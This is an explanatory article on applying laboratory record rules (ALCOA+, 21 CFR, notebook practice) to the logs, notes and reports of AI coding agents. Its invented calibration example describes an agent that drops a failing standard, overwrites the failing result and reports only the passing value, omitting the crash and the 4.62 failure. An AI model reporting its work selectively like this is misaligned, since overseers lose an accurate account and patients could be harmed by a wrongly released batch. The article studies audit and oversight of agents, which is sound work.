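# Laboratory record standards (ALCOA+ and notebook rules) applied to the records of AI agents

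## What do regulated laboratories and notebook keepers require of a record?

A laboratory record documents what someone did and saw during an experiment or test. It may be a notebook page, a printed slip from a balance or a data file from an instrument. Governments set rules for these records where people's health depends on the results. Drug manufacturers follow current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), and laboratories that study a product's safety before it is tried on humans follow good laboratory practice (GLP). These and related rules are known collectively as GxP. Inspectors summarise the requirements for records as ALCOA, which stands for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. ALCOA+ adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. Research laboratories outside these rules have their own practices, which centre on the bound notebook and were strongly influenced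 by patent disputes.

These rules were developed for people who kept records by hand and, later, on computers. AI agents now produce records too. They are language models that carry out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a file editor, a command line or a laboratory instrument. The software around the model can log every step, and the agent usually writes a report of its work at the end. Whether either record would pass in a regulated laboratory depends on the inspector's requirements, which are much more specific than the nine ALCOA+ adjectives.

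### From a speaker's slide to a standard

The acronym ALCOA began as a speaker's memory aid at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Stan Woollen had been an FDA field investigator for 15 years when he moved to its headquarters. About a year later he took over the job of Paul Lepore, a principal architect of the GLP regulations of 1978. The job involved a lot of public speaking, and Woollen (2010) recounts in *Data Quality and the Origin of ALCOA* that he organised his talks around acronyms he could easily remember. At some point in the early 1990s, he was short of room on a slide and put in the name of the aluminium company as a prompt to himself. A listener asked what it meant. Woollen had to answer that question so often that quality staff came to know the acronym, and he could eventually leave it on a slide without explanation.

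*Is Traceability the Glue for ALCOA, ALCOA+, or ALCOA++*, a column in the trade journal Spectroscopy, says Woollen was training fellow inspectors and thinking of kitchen foil when he coined "ALCOA", a slightly different account that still credits him with the word. Woollen claims credit only for the word. He writes that the qualities it stands for were already scattered through the FDA's regulations, and that in his opinion the good laboratory practice (GLP) rules were the first to bring them together.

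ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers, traces the four later qualities to a reflection paper on electronic source data by a working group of European clinical-trial inspectors. The FDA has kept to five terms. Its *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) defines data integrity as the completeness, consistency and accuracy of data, and adds that such data should have the ALCOA qualities, so the definition already includes two of the later four, complete and consistent. The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), defines all nine qualities in its *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018) but prefers the shorter acronym, on the grounds that the "+" only adds emphasis and the choice of acronym makes "no difference in expectations". Newer European texts add a tenth quality, traceable, and call the longer list ALCOA++.

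### What each quality means

*Attributable* means that a reader can link each entry both to the person who made it and to the thing observed. In MHRA's example, the figure 3.5 has no meaning without "sodium chloride batch 1234", the unit (mg), the name of the analyst, J Smith, and a date. These details are metadata, and MHRA treats them as an integral part of the record. When the person doing the work cannot write, such as an operator who must stay sterile or a pathologist dissecting an animal, MHRA accepts a scribe if the scribe writes during the work and the record names both people. The person who did the work countersigns afterwards wherever possible.

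A *legible* record is one that people can read now and in the future, which is why Woollen ties legibility to a durable medium such as pen and ink. Corrections must also leave the original entry readable. A technician who has written down the wrong weight draws a line through it and writes the right one beside it. Using correction fluid would break the rule even if the new figure were right.

An entry is *contemporaneous* if its author wrote it at the time of the observation. For example, a microbiologist counting bacterial colonies on a petri dish notes the number at the bench, because nobody can recount the colonies once the dish is gone. Woollen writes that the more promptly someone records an observation, the better the data.

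An *original* record is the first capture of the information or a certified true copy. Pacific Rim Consulting's *Recording Raw Data/Documentation* (2020), a set of training slides, describes a technician who pencilled observations on notebook paper, copied them onto the laboratory's tracking sheets and threw the notes away. The tracking sheets may have been correct, but nobody could check them without the notes. The FDA expressly rules out this practice in its 2018 guidance, along with electronic storage that lets users manipulate data without leaving a permanent trace.

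Woollen calls *accurate* the most intuitive of the five ALCOA attributes, but the GLP rules make it more specific. They require a laboratory's quality assurance unit to ensure that the final report accurately describes how the study was conducted and that its results reflect the raw data. An auditor might recalculate a mean weight in the report from the twelve weights in the notebook. Accuracy in this sense is partly agreement between the report and the data recorded during the study.

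A *complete* record includes all the data, including what went wrong. Suppose a tablet sample fails a purity test on Monday and a second sample passes on Tuesday. Both results stay in the file, and anyone who wants to discount Monday's must investigate it and justify the decision in writing. The FDA calls the practice of testing different samples until one passes "testing into compliance".

MHRA explains *consistent* as self-consistent, meaning that the parts of the record must agree with one another. A notebook fails this requirement if it dates the reading of a culture two days before its incubation started, whichever date is wrong.

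*Enduring* data last for as long as the laboratory has to keep them, so ink that fades in sunlight may be unsuitable. *Available* data are ready when a reviewer or inspector asks for them. A notebook in an unlabelled box in a retired chemist's garage may be enduring but not available.

A careful record of a badly designed assay can have all nine qualities, because none of them concerns whether the work was good. MHRA points out that integrity controls do not guarantee the quality of the data. Regulators want the record so that someone else can find out that the design was bad.

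### The rules that bind

Guidance from the FDA or MHRA is advice. The FDA prints "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" at the head of its document and explains that "should" means something it recommends without requiring. The force comes from regulations, which in the United States sit in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). Part 211 covers the manufacture of finished medicines, part 58 covers GLP studies and part 11 covers electronic records and signatures. Five provisions carry most of the weight:

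- Section 211.100(b) obliges manufacturers to follow their written procedures and to document the work "at the time of performance", in the words of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Written procedures; deviations* (2019). They must also record and justify any deviation.
- Section 211.180 obliges them to keep "original records", "true copies" or other "accurate reproductions of the original records". On the FDA's reading, a true copy preserves the content and meaning of the original, with all the metadata that a reader needs to reconstruct the activity.
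- Section 211.194(a) demands "complete data derived from all tests", and has a second person review laboratory records for accuracy, completeness and compliance with established standards.
- Section 58.130(e) is the fullest statement of the five original letters. Laboratory staff must record data "directly, promptly, and legibly in ink", date each entry on the day and sign or initial it, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) has it. A change must leave the original entry visible.
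- Section 11.10(e) carries the same idea over to computers. It calls for secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of the entries and actions by which operators create, modify or delete electronic records.

Section 58.130(e) exempts automated data collection systems from the rule about ink, but it still requires the laboratory to identify, at the time of input, the individual responsible for direct data input. For electronic records, the FDA expects whoever reviews a record to also review its audit trail, the log of changes made to it, and compares this to assessing the cross-outs on a paper page.

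Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug is legally adulterated if its manufacturer did not conform to CGMP, even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself. The FDA issued its 2018 guidance after its inspectors found a growing number of data integrity violations, which had already led to warning letters, import alerts and consent decrees.

### The habits of the notebook

Researchers outside GxP learn record keeping from manuals and from their supervisors. Howard Kanare's *Writing the Laboratory Notebook* (American Chemical Society, 1985) is the manual that others cite. Shankar (1999), an article on archiving scientific records, describes it as among the most exhaustive on the subject and quotes its ideal of a notebook that holds "unambiguous statements of 'the truth'". Training slides from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2024) still included it on their reading list.

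NIH's *Guidelines for Scientific Record Keeping in the Intramural Research Program* (2008) defines a notebook as "a record of both physical and mental activity", so it includes the reason for an experiment, the researcher's interpretation and the next step as well as the method, materials and findings. For work that might lead to a patent, the guidelines are stricter and call for a bound volume with numbered pages, written in ink and in chronological order, with no pages skipped. The researcher signs and dates each entry. Whoever corrects a mistake draws a single line through it, never erasing it, and initials and dates the correction. Graphs and printouts are permanently attached, with a signature on both the attachment and the page.

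The *Guide for Keeping Laboratory Records*, an older NIH document from the National Cancer Institute, is blunter and gives its reasons. It tells researchers not to use a loose-leaf or spiral notebook, because the pages are so easy to alter or rip out that the patent office "gives it no credence". Researchers should also avoid large blank spaces, which suggest that someone filled in the book out of order, and should explain each deletion in the margin. Indiana University similarly tells its researchers that numbered pages in a permanent binding are evidence that nobody has removed or inserted a page, and that ink helps to show that nobody has erased or altered the text.

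Recording failures is as much a norm as using ink, though it takes more self-discipline. Slides from NIH (2014) call for records of "successful & unsuccessful studies", and Reed College's *Laboratory Notebooks* warns students against an "overly tidy notebook that has been whitewashed of mistakes". The warning is aimed at ordinary vanity more than at fraud. People who recopy their notes neatly tend to leave out mistakes and failed attempts, which the next person often needs to know about.

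Notebook rules also have a witness, someone who understands the work but did not share in the invention, read, sign and date the entries at intervals. The National Cancer Institute's guide calls for one witness for every page and two for a page with a key insight, and it excludes anyone directly involved in the research. The 2008 guidelines are looser and accept a technician who carried out experiments under the inventor's direction. They also suggest choosing someone the laboratory will still be able to reach in several years. Patent law has its own cases on how much weight the signature carries in court.

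Few of these habits depend on paper. The NIH barred its in-house researchers from starting new paper notebooks after 30 June 2024, reversing the older guide, which told readers not to rely on electronic records for documentation. The National Cancer Institute has since restated the old rules for software. It says researchers should time-stamp entries, store them on media that nobody can modify (such as "write once, read many" storage), lock access with passcodes, and have the system automatically attach the identity of each author or witness. In paper notebooks, binding and page numbers were a simple way to make tampering evident.

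### Two reasons for the trouble

GxP record rules exist so that an outsider can reconstruct what happened. According to the MHRA, their main purpose is confidence in the quality and integrity of the data, for the sake of patients and products, and "being able to reconstruct activities". An inspector can trace a batch of tablets from its certificate back to the test result, the instrument's file, and the analyst and hour of the test. A missing record at any step would prevent this. The FDA therefore speaks well of bound, paginated notebooks stamped by a document control group, which make a missing page or an unofficial notebook easy to spot.

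Notebook rules come instead from disputes over who thought of something first. The 2008 guidelines tell researchers that good records can prove they were the first to conceive of an invention. The National Cancer Institute's guide opens with the story that Daniel Drawbaugh invented the telephone before Alexander Graham Bell but lost the credit because Bell kept better records. The guide presents this as fact, but the claim is contested, and the Supreme Court rejected it in 1888. The date of conception also matters less than it did, because American law has generally favoured the first inventor to file for applications filed since March 2013. NIH (2024) still lists patent applications and disputes among the uses of a notebook, along with defence against accusations of misconduct. Kanare also told reporters, in The Scientist's *Misconduct Case Stresses Importance of Good Notekeeping*, that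 meticulous notes are essential to industrial scientists for patent protection.

Inspectors and patent lawyers want different things from a record. An inspector cares most about data, especially data the company would rather not show. A patent lawyer wants dated ideas, so the National Cancer Institute, in its guide, invites researchers to write down brainstorming and "wild speculations". It also advises them to avoid the words "obvious" and "abandoned", because an opponent could use them in a dispute. This is advice about how to word an honest record, but it fits awkwardly with the instruction to write everything down. Inventors also have a motive to backdate entries, which is why notebook practice relies so heavily on a witness. The nearest counterpart in a drug company is the second-person reviewer, who checks the record for errors and omissions. A notebook witness vouches only that the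 page existed on the date of signing and that they, as a competent colleague, read and understood it.

The table below matches notebook norms to the ALCOA+ qualities they serve. The match is imperfect because rules about ink and binding cannot make an entry accurate, and ALCOA+ has no term for witnessing.

| Notebook norm | ALCOA+ qualities it serves |
|---|---|
| Bound book, numbered pages, none skipped | Complete, consistent |
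| Permanent ink | Legible, enduring |
| Date on every entry | Contemporaneous |
| Author's signature or initials | Attributable |
| Single-line correction with reason, initials and date | Legible, original, attributable |
| Printouts fixed permanently into the book | Original, complete |
| Failed and unsuccessful work kept | Complete |
| Backup copy in another building, catalogue of notebooks | Enduring, available |
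| Witness's signature and date | Supports attributable and contemporaneous; no quality of its own |
| No matching norm | Accurate (GxP rules rely on second-person review and quality assurance) |

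## What records does an AI agent leave behind?

An analyst records the readings, the reasoning and the conclusion in one bound notebook. An AI agent doing the same job leaves records in several places, and it writes only some of them. The rest come from the harness, the software around the model that runs the tools the model calls and returns the results.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, sort the records of coding agents into a plan, a log and a report. The agent writes the plan and the report, while the harness records the log as the agent works. Agents also produce reasoning text, notes for their own use and changed files. Because plans usually end up in the log or the notes, this leaves five kinds of record: action log, reasoning text, working notes, changed files and work report.

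Two widely used agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, illustrate this. Both are programming tools, but they handle a script that analyses laboratory data in the same way as other code. Claude Code accounts for 82.9% of the 5,851 developer sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed.

### The action log

Claude Code keeps a text file for each session and adds to it continuously. According to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, each line of the file is a separate entry, which may be a message, a tool call or its result, a request that the harness sent to the model, or metadata. *Claude Code Transcript Format*, an unofficial description, lists the fields on every line, including the time, the session's identifier, the software version and the identifier of the preceding entry, which links the lines in a chain. Tool results also have an error marker. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude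 Code Adapter*, the documentation for a monitoring tool that collects these files, describes them as complete, with full tool inputs and results.

Codex CLI also writes one file per session. *Codex CLI Session Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) lists its contents as every prompt, model response, tool call, approval decision (the user's answer when the agent asks permission to do something) and token count, all with times. The files are append-only, meaning that Codex adds lines without changing earlier ones (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Session History*). A separate database makes them searchable.

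The harness writes the log, but some of the text in it comes from other sources. The model generates the commands in tool calls and the messages to the user. The output of a command comes from the computer that ran it, though the agent may have written the script that printed it.

Codex CLI and Claude Code both keep a log by default, and users can turn it off. Codex CLI's "ephemeral" option stops it from writing the file (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Rollout Files*), and Claude Code has equivalent settings.

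People seldom read these files. Vaughan says most developers ignore them until something goes wrong. One reason is their length. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted 355,942 tool calls in the 5,475 sessions that had any, about 65 per session. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) describe such logs as often too long and complex for non-technical users, and they built a system that turns them into step-by-step reports with pointers back to the log. The harness reads the files most regularly, to restore a conversation when the user resumes it.

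The log can also hold more than the model is working from. When a session grows too long, Claude Code replaces the earlier part of the model's working text with a summary (context compaction). If the user later resumes the session, the harness loads the latest summary and the messages it did not cover, but not the messages it replaced. Users can also ask for a summary of part of a session, and Anthropic says the original messages stay in the session file in that case.

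### Reasoning text

Before it answers, and often between tool calls, a current model works through the problem in text. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no display setting returns this raw chain of thought, but a developer can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. By default, Anthropic's current models return only an encrypted copy of the reasoning, called a signature. The developer's software sends the signature back with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts it so that the model can continue from where it left off.

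McCanna opened Claude Code's session files to inspect the reasoning and found a 600-character signature but no text. OpenAI similarly does not expose raw reasoning, according to *Reasoning models*, its guide from the time of GPT-5.5. The company supplies a summary only if the developer requests one, and it can return an encrypted version of the reasoning for use in later requests.

Little of this text therefore reaches the files that researchers can study. Only 670 of the sessions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection (11.5%) contain any, and the median length is 40 characters, about seven words. They take this as a sign that the text is a summary. They also cite earlier work that found a model's stated reasoning can diverge from the process that produced its answer, so readers would need some caution even with the full text.

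Some of Anthropic's models also write short progress updates between tool calls. In one of the company's examples, the model reports the cause of a fault and names the file it is about to edit. Developers can choose to receive these updates as readable text while the rest of the reasoning stays hidden.

### Working notes

Each Claude Code session starts with a fresh context window, so the harness lets the model save notes for later sessions, a feature Anthropic calls auto memory. The notes cover the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, ongoing work and decisions, and where to find outside information. They are plain text files that the user can read, edit or delete. If a note begins with a metadata header, the harness adds the time of writing. At the start of each later session, the harness loads the index to the notes, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes.

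These notes are selective by design, closer to handover notes than to a full log of the work. Claude does not save notes in every session, and it skips anything it could work out from the project's files, including fixes it made while debugging.

Claude Code can give the model a scratchpad folder for temporary material that does not belong in the project, such as intermediate results, helper scripts and drafts, according to Anthropic. The folder is available only under certain conditions, including that the user signs in with a claude.ai account.

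Some agents also keep a task list. In 1,211 of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the agent used a structured tool to do this. An agent typically writes the list early and describes the tasks in terms of the user's request. The plans it states in prose usually come later, after it has read the code, and cover the next few steps. In the 535 sessions that had both, the two matched poorly, with an average agreement score of 0.275, where 1 would be a perfect match. A reviewer therefore can't assume that an agent's task list shows the plan it was following later in the session.

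The agent is the main reader of its working notes, either later in the same session or in another one. Users can open the files, and Claude Code has a command for browsing them.

### Changed files

An agent can change a file through the harness's editing tool or by running a command or script that writes to disk. The method it uses can determine whether earlier versions of the file survive.

Claude Code takes a checkpoint of the project at each user prompt, so that the user can undo what followed. The checkpoints cover only changes made with its own editing tools. Anthropic says that they do not track files modified by commands and usually miss edits by subagents, which are agents that the main agent gives part of the task. Anthropic tells developers who build their own software on Claude Code that the Write, Edit and NotebookEdit tools trigger a backup.

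Anthropic presents checkpoints as a means of quick recovery and recommends version control, such as Git, for a permanent history. Git stores a snapshot of a project, called a commit, only when a person or an agent tells it to, so a project with one commit a day has no Git history of the versions in between.

Another coding agent, Cline, keeps its own Git repository, separate from the user's. By default, it automatically commits the state of the project's files there after each tool use, including commands.

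The person who set the task normally reads the files or a diff, which shows the lines that differ between two versions.

### The work report

After its last tool call, an agent usually writes a closing message to the person who gave it the task. Of the 5,851 sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, 5,450 had one. OpenAI recommends that developers label an agent's messages as either commentary or final answer, because software that loses the label may treat an interim remark as the final answer.

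The agent's final message is the record that people read. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe an ordinary pattern in which a developer delegates a task, steps away, returns to a message about edited files and passing tests, perhaps glances at a diff and moves on. They also cite interviews in which seventeen developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review. The reports in their collection referred to only about one action in eleven. The harness saves the message in the session file along with the tool calls it describes.

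### An invented calibration run

In this invented example, a quality-control analyst asks an agent to calculate the concentration of a drug in a sample. The company may release the batch only if the result is at least 4.8 µg/mL. An instrument has measured the sample and five standards, which are solutions of known concentration. The standards contain 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 µg/mL and gave readings of 0.01, 0.21, 0.40, 0.75 and 0.80. The sample gave a reading of 0.50.

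The agent has to fit a straight line to the standards and use it to convert the sample's reading into a concentration. R² measures how closely the standards lie to the line, with 1 for a perfect fit. The agent is Claude Code with its default settings, working from a single prompt in a folder without Git. It writes three scripts in its scratchpad and runs them one after another. The first and third print their results on the screen and save them in results.csv.

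| Script | Standards used | Fitted line (*c* is concentration) | R² | Sample (µg/mL) | Against the 4.8 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | reading = 0.010 + 0.1060*c* | 0.967 | 4.62 | Fail |
| Second | None (crashes) | None | None | None | None |
| Third | 0, 2, 4, 8 | reading = 0.010 + 0.0986*c* | 0.9999 | 4.97 | Pass |

The sample's concentration is (0.50 − 0.010) ÷ 0.1060 = 4.62 µg/mL by the first line and (0.50 − 0.010) ÷ 0.0986 = 4.97 µg/mL by the third. The 6 µg/mL standard accounts for the whole difference. The line through the other four standards predicts a reading of 0.60 for it, but the instrument gave 0.75. Including this point makes the line steeper, which lowers the concentration calculated from the same sample reading. Someone may have prepared the standard wrongly, or the reading may be sound, but nobody in the example checks. The third script overwrites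 results.csv, and the agent reports only the third fit.

The *action log* would hold the text of all three scripts and the commands that ran them. It would also hold the figures 0.967 and 4.62, the error message from the crash, and the figures 0.9999 and 4.97, each with a time. The log would include the first result because the script printed it. If the script had saved its figures to the file and printed only "done", the log would contain the method but not the 4.62, and a reviewer would have to rerun the calculation.

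The *reasoning text* would be blank apart from the encrypted signatures. If the analyst had asked for summaries, there might be a sentence by another model about why the agent left out the 6 µg/mL standard. A reviewer would want to know whether the agent dropped it because the reading looked wrong or because 4.62 was a failing result, but could not tell from the scripts.

The *working notes* would mainly be the three scripts in the scratchpad. The agent might also save a memory note that this calibration leaves out the 6 µg/mL standard, since Claude saves decisions about ongoing work. An agent in a later session could then read the note and leave the standard out again.

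Among the *changed files*, results.csv would contain 0.9999 and 4.97. The version with 4.62 would be gone, because a script wrote the file and Claude Code's checkpoints do not track changes made by scripts. Even if the agent had used the editing tool, rewinding would not have recovered that version, because the only checkpoint dates from before the prompt, when results.csv did not exist. Cline's snapshots would include the first version, because Cline takes one after every command.

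The *work report* might read: "Calibration complete (R² = 0.9999). The sample contains 4.97 µg/mL, above the 4.8 µg/mL limit, so it passes." Both results match results.csv. The report omits the crash, the missing standard and the failing result of 4.62, which is a few entries earlier in the session file. The analyst will probably read only this one of the five records.

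## Who made each entry?

An inspector who opened results.csv after the hypothetical calibration run would want to know who left out the 6 µg/mL standard. The computer would list the analyst as the file's owner, because the agent's scripts ran under the analyst's account. But the analyst never saw the first fit and did not choose the second. In a paper notebook, the handwriting and initials would have shown who left out the standard.

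### One person, one log-in, one signature

Regulators read "attributable" strictly. The FDA expects drug companies to be able to trace each change in a record to a specific individual, so it rejects shared log-ins. If three analysts sign in to the chromatography software as "lab1", the software cannot identify which of them reprocessed a result. The FDA accepts shared accounts only for viewing data. A second-person reviewer needs a personal account even if they change nothing, because the record must also attribute the review to someone.

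Part 11 of the federal code (*Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, 1997; current text in the eCFR) adds rules for electronic signatures. Each signature must be unique to one person and never reused by anyone else, and the company must verify that person's identity before issuing it (section 11.100). Unless it relies on biometrics, a signature needs at least two components, such as a user code and a password. Only its owner may use it, and the company must run the system so that anyone else's attempt to use it would require at least two people to collude (section 11.200). The signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship.

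The audit-trail rule in section 11.10(e) requires the date and time of operators' entries but does not mention their names. Neighbouring provisions limit access to authorised individuals. Under the FDA's guidance, the audit trail of a chromatography run should include the user name.

The GLP rule for automated data collection requires laboratories to identify only the individual responsible for the input, who need not have written the number down. When a balance sends weights to a computer, for example, the laboratory names the person responsible for its data. FindLaw's *Conduct of a nonclinical laboratory study* (2025) reproduces the rule, which also requires anyone who later changes an automated entry to give a reason and a date, and the record must again identify the responsible individual.

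This is the closest the older rules come to an AI agent, and a laboratory could reasonably start from it. The comparison is limited, though, because a balance, unlike an agent, does not decide which readings to keep.

### Six facts behind an agent's entry

To attribute an entry that an agent made, a reader needs to know more than one name:

- **The person who gave the task.** In the calibration run, this is the analyst, who has to answer for the result.
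- **The agent instance**, meaning the particular run with its own instructions and context. Two runs of the same agent might treat the 6 µg/mL standard differently because only one of them loaded a memory note about it.
- **The model version.** A company can change the model while the harness, the agent's name and the account all stay the same.
- **The subagent**, if the main agent handed over part of the work.
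- **The tool and its version.** If a fault in one release of a curve-fitting library affected the figure of 4.97, the laboratory would have to find every result that the release produced.
- **The account** under which the entry reached the file or database, since this determines what the agent had permission to change.

Instrument records already combine two of these identities. The FDA's examples of metadata include the user ID of the person who conducted a test and the ID of the instrument. An agent's entry needs both, in more detail, because the agent is software that does part of the analyst's job.

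Some of the six facts, such as the session and the software version, are easy to find in the action log, but they are not copied with the result. If the analyst copies 4.97 into the laboratory's database, the new entry will show the analyst's name and the time of copying.

### How attribution gets lost

The most common cause of unclear authorship is probably that the agent works under a person's account. If that person also types entries into the same database, both sets of entries will appear under one name, and a reader could not tell them apart.

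When an AI agent works under an analyst's account, the record identifies a responsible person but can misstate who made a choice. The FDA objects to shared log-ins because they do not identify a unique individual, and here there is one. A spreadsheet macro that recalculates a column also saves the file in the analyst's name, but it performs the same steps each time, so the laboratory can test them in advance. The agent in the example chose which standard to drop, and a record in the analyst's name attributes that choice to someone who did not make it.

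Attribution can also disappear inside the agent's own text. Suppose the calibration agent had asked a subagent to check the standards. The subagent replies that the 6 µg/mL standard may reflect a pipetting error, and the main agent writes in its report that someone prepared the standard incorrectly. This reads as the main agent's own finding. A reader who doubted it would need the subagent's log, which the report doesn't cite.

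Edits can also obscure who wrote an entry. The analyst might add a sentence about the missing standard to the agent's report and round 4.97 to 5.0. An ordinary text file keeps only the final wording, so attributing the whole report to either of them would be wrong. The same problem arises when an agent tidies a person's notes. Applying the GLP rule on changes to every edit would deal with both cases, but word processors and chat windows do not enforce it.

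### Seven months of a shared notebook

A materials laboratory in China counted how many of the writes to its electronic notebook, APS ELN, came from agents (Penkov and Shen, 2026, *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*). Seven people and several language-model processes wrote in the notebook between March and October 2026. The agents connect through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to call tools. They made 2,043 of the 7,710 writes, or 26%.

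Those 2,043 writes came from two accounts. One belonged to Penkov, the first author. The other was an agent account, which an autonomous experimental agent shared with an orchestrator, a process that wrote notebook records from the agent's session logs. For each write, the notebook's audit trail stores the entry's type and identifier, the operation, the account, the time and whether the write came through the MCP server.

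The mark lets a reader separate what Penkov typed from what an agent wrote under Penkov's account, which an account name alone could not do. It does not help with the agent account, through which both processes used the server. The orchestrator was in effect a scribe for the experimental agent. The British regulator accepts human scribes only if the record names both people, but this audit trail names neither process.

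Writing speed is a rough check on whether a person or software made the entries. Within a working session, the median gap between agents' writes was one second under Penkov's account and two seconds under the agent account. For the six people with more than 100 manual writes, the median gap ranged from 9 to 23 seconds. Speed might show that software made a long run of entries, but it is little help with a single entry and cannot identify which agent was responsible.

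A single import accounts for 269 of the agents' writes. It ran through the MCP server under Penkov's account, copied results from the laboratory's previous notebook, and created 91 items, including 85 specimens. The sample codes date from December 2023 to April 2025, before the new audit trail began. The trail correctly attributes the copying, but finding out who prepared a specimen requires checking the previous notebook. Specimen descriptions in three projects cite that notebook's records in free text, and Penkov and Shen checked three of these descriptions against the original records.

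The audit trail also has no field for the model. Penkov and Shen name Claude Opus 5.5 in their acknowledgements as the model behind the agent, the test sessions and the drafting assistants, but a reader could not confirm from the trail which model made a particular write in April.

The laboratory has since redesigned the notebook so that a stored number can be linked to its source file and to the version of the program that read it. In a trial of the new design, one agent recorded the preparation and measurement of a coating and stored 18 values, and a second agent fitted a curve and stored four more. The fields that Penkov and Shen describe for stored values identify the file, the reading program, its version and the name of the quantity, but not the agent that stored the value.

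The counts come from one laboratory, and Penkov owns the company that develops the notebook. The database also served as a test bed for the software during those months, so the mix of accounts may not be typical. A language-model coding agent computed the figures under Penkov's rules. Others can check the figures because the scripts and a pseudonymised copy of the audit trail are in a public archive.

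### What the remedies record

When a coding agent such as Claude Code saves its work in Git, it can add a trailer, a line at the end of the commit message that names the agent as co-author. The trailer usually gives a name and an email address, and it applies to the whole commit. If the agent wrote forty lines of a commit and the analyst wrote two, the trailer does not show who wrote which. The trailer is also ordinary text, so whoever makes the commit can leave it out. The calibration run took place in a folder without Git, so there was no commit to label.

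Line-level attribution formats are more precise. They map each range of lines in a file to a person or a model, and can add the model's name and a link to the conversation. This would separate the forty lines from the two. These formats work better for scripts than for results, though. A script wrote the line in results.csv that contains 4.97, so neither the analyst nor the model typed it.

A laboratory can also give each agent its own account. This fits the FDA's guidance, which recommends technical limits on who can alter data and test methods. The company could let an agent add results but not change specifications. Penkov and Shen's laboratory only partly separated its agents, since its agent account covered two processes. To separate them fully, each process would need its own account, linked to a responsible person. Section 211.68(b), in the eCFR, lets only "authorized personnel" change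 production and control records, and it would be hard to argue that an agent is personnel. The company would probably have to justify the agent's permissions through an employee's.

The most detailed proposal is a logging format by Raza Sharif of CyberSecAI, a British company. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) lists "no linkage between agent identity and logged actions" among the faults of current logs. Every record must include identifiers for the agent and the session, the version of the agent's software, the type of action and its outcome. Records also form a chain that exposes later tampering.

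The model's name is optional, so a log that followed the format exactly could show that version 2.1.0 of a calibration agent dropped the standard without showing which language model was running. When one agent delegates to another, the record must identify the receiving agent. Agents that work in parallel need separate sessions, and the parent's delegation record must refer to the child's session, but the format lists no delegation field for that reference.

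The format has no listed field for the person who set the task. It can record a person as the operator who overrode an action, or as the one to whom the agent escalated a decision. For privacy, Sharif recommends identifying the operator by a pseudonym or role. A drug company would need a separate, secure list matching pseudonyms to staff, because Part 11 requires a printed name on signed records.

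The table compares the notebook's audit trail, as Penkov and Shen describe it, with Sharif's format.

| Fact needed | Audit trail in Penkov and Shen's notebook | Sharif's Agent Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|
| Person who gave the task | No separate field | No listed field |
| Agent instance | Account only, which two processes shared | Agent and session identifiers, required |
| Model version | No field | Optional |
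| Subagent | No field | Receiving agent's identifier, required when delegating |
| Tool and version | Mark for writes through the MCP server | Tool name required for tool calls, version optional |
| Account | Required | No listed field, only an optional note on the type of credential |

Sharif's format is far from being a standard. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Such drafts expire after six months unless updated, and the current version, dated 19 August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027. The IETF's page for the first version, from March, lists Sharif as an individual author, with no publication stream or responsible director. The August version mentions feedback from independent implementers, which suggests that a few people have tried the format.

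Other proposals are at a similar stage. Mirja Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session on tracing what agents do and delegate, but the IETF declined on 6 July, according to the request's history (Kühlewind, 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*). A September draft architecture on the IETF site argues for such work because existing audit records often capture isolated events and do not consistently represent delegation or what the user intended.

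### Can an agent sign?

An agent can sign a record in a technical sense. Sharif's format includes an optional signature. Software computes a short digital fingerprint of the finished record and signs it with a private key that belongs to the agent. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a holder of the private key signed that exact record. The signature proves only that a program with access to the key produced it. If the harness holds the key, it can sign whatever the model generates, and if two agents have the same key, the signature doesn't show which one signed.

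There is also disagreement over whether logs should be signed with the agent's key. Sharif points out that an agent that writes its own log could omit or alter records. For agents whose identity an outside authority has verified, the draft recommends that an independent component, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools, write the log and sign it with its own key. However, the draft's procedure for checking a log tests every signature against the agent's public key, so a program that followed it literally would reject the gateway's records. AGTP-LOG, a May draft also hosted by the IETF (2026), avoids this conflict because the platform that operates the log signs the entries with a key the agent cannot access.

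Under Part 11, an AI agent cannot sign a record in its own right. The eCFR text defines an electronic signature as the equivalent of an individual's handwritten signature, which an individual has "executed, adopted, or authorized". This also applies to cryptographic signatures, because the same section defines a digital signature as a type of electronic signature. To deter falsification, companies must also have written policies that hold individuals responsible for actions under their signatures. A company can withdraw an agent that falsifies records, but that prospect would probably not deter the agent.

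Section 11.200 makes it very hard to argue that the word "authorized" lets an analyst have an agent apply the analyst's signature. Only the genuine owner may use a signature, and use by anyone else is supposed to require collusion, but an agent with a stored password could sign without any. Staying logged in does not help, because someone who signs several records in one session must use every signature component the first time and at least one component that only they can use for each later signing.

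An agent can therefore be named in a regulated record, in as much detail as the laboratory can capture, while a person signs. The action log may not need a signature at all, since Part 11 calls for computer-generated audit trails. But if the laboratory relies on the work report as the record of a test, someone has to sign for the test, and the meaning printed beside the signature should match what that person did. Penkov and Shen's own paper divides the work this way. A coding agent matched the notebook's stored values against the instrument files, Penkov independently verified every row of the resulting table, and the authors took responsibility for the text while naming the model that helped draft it.

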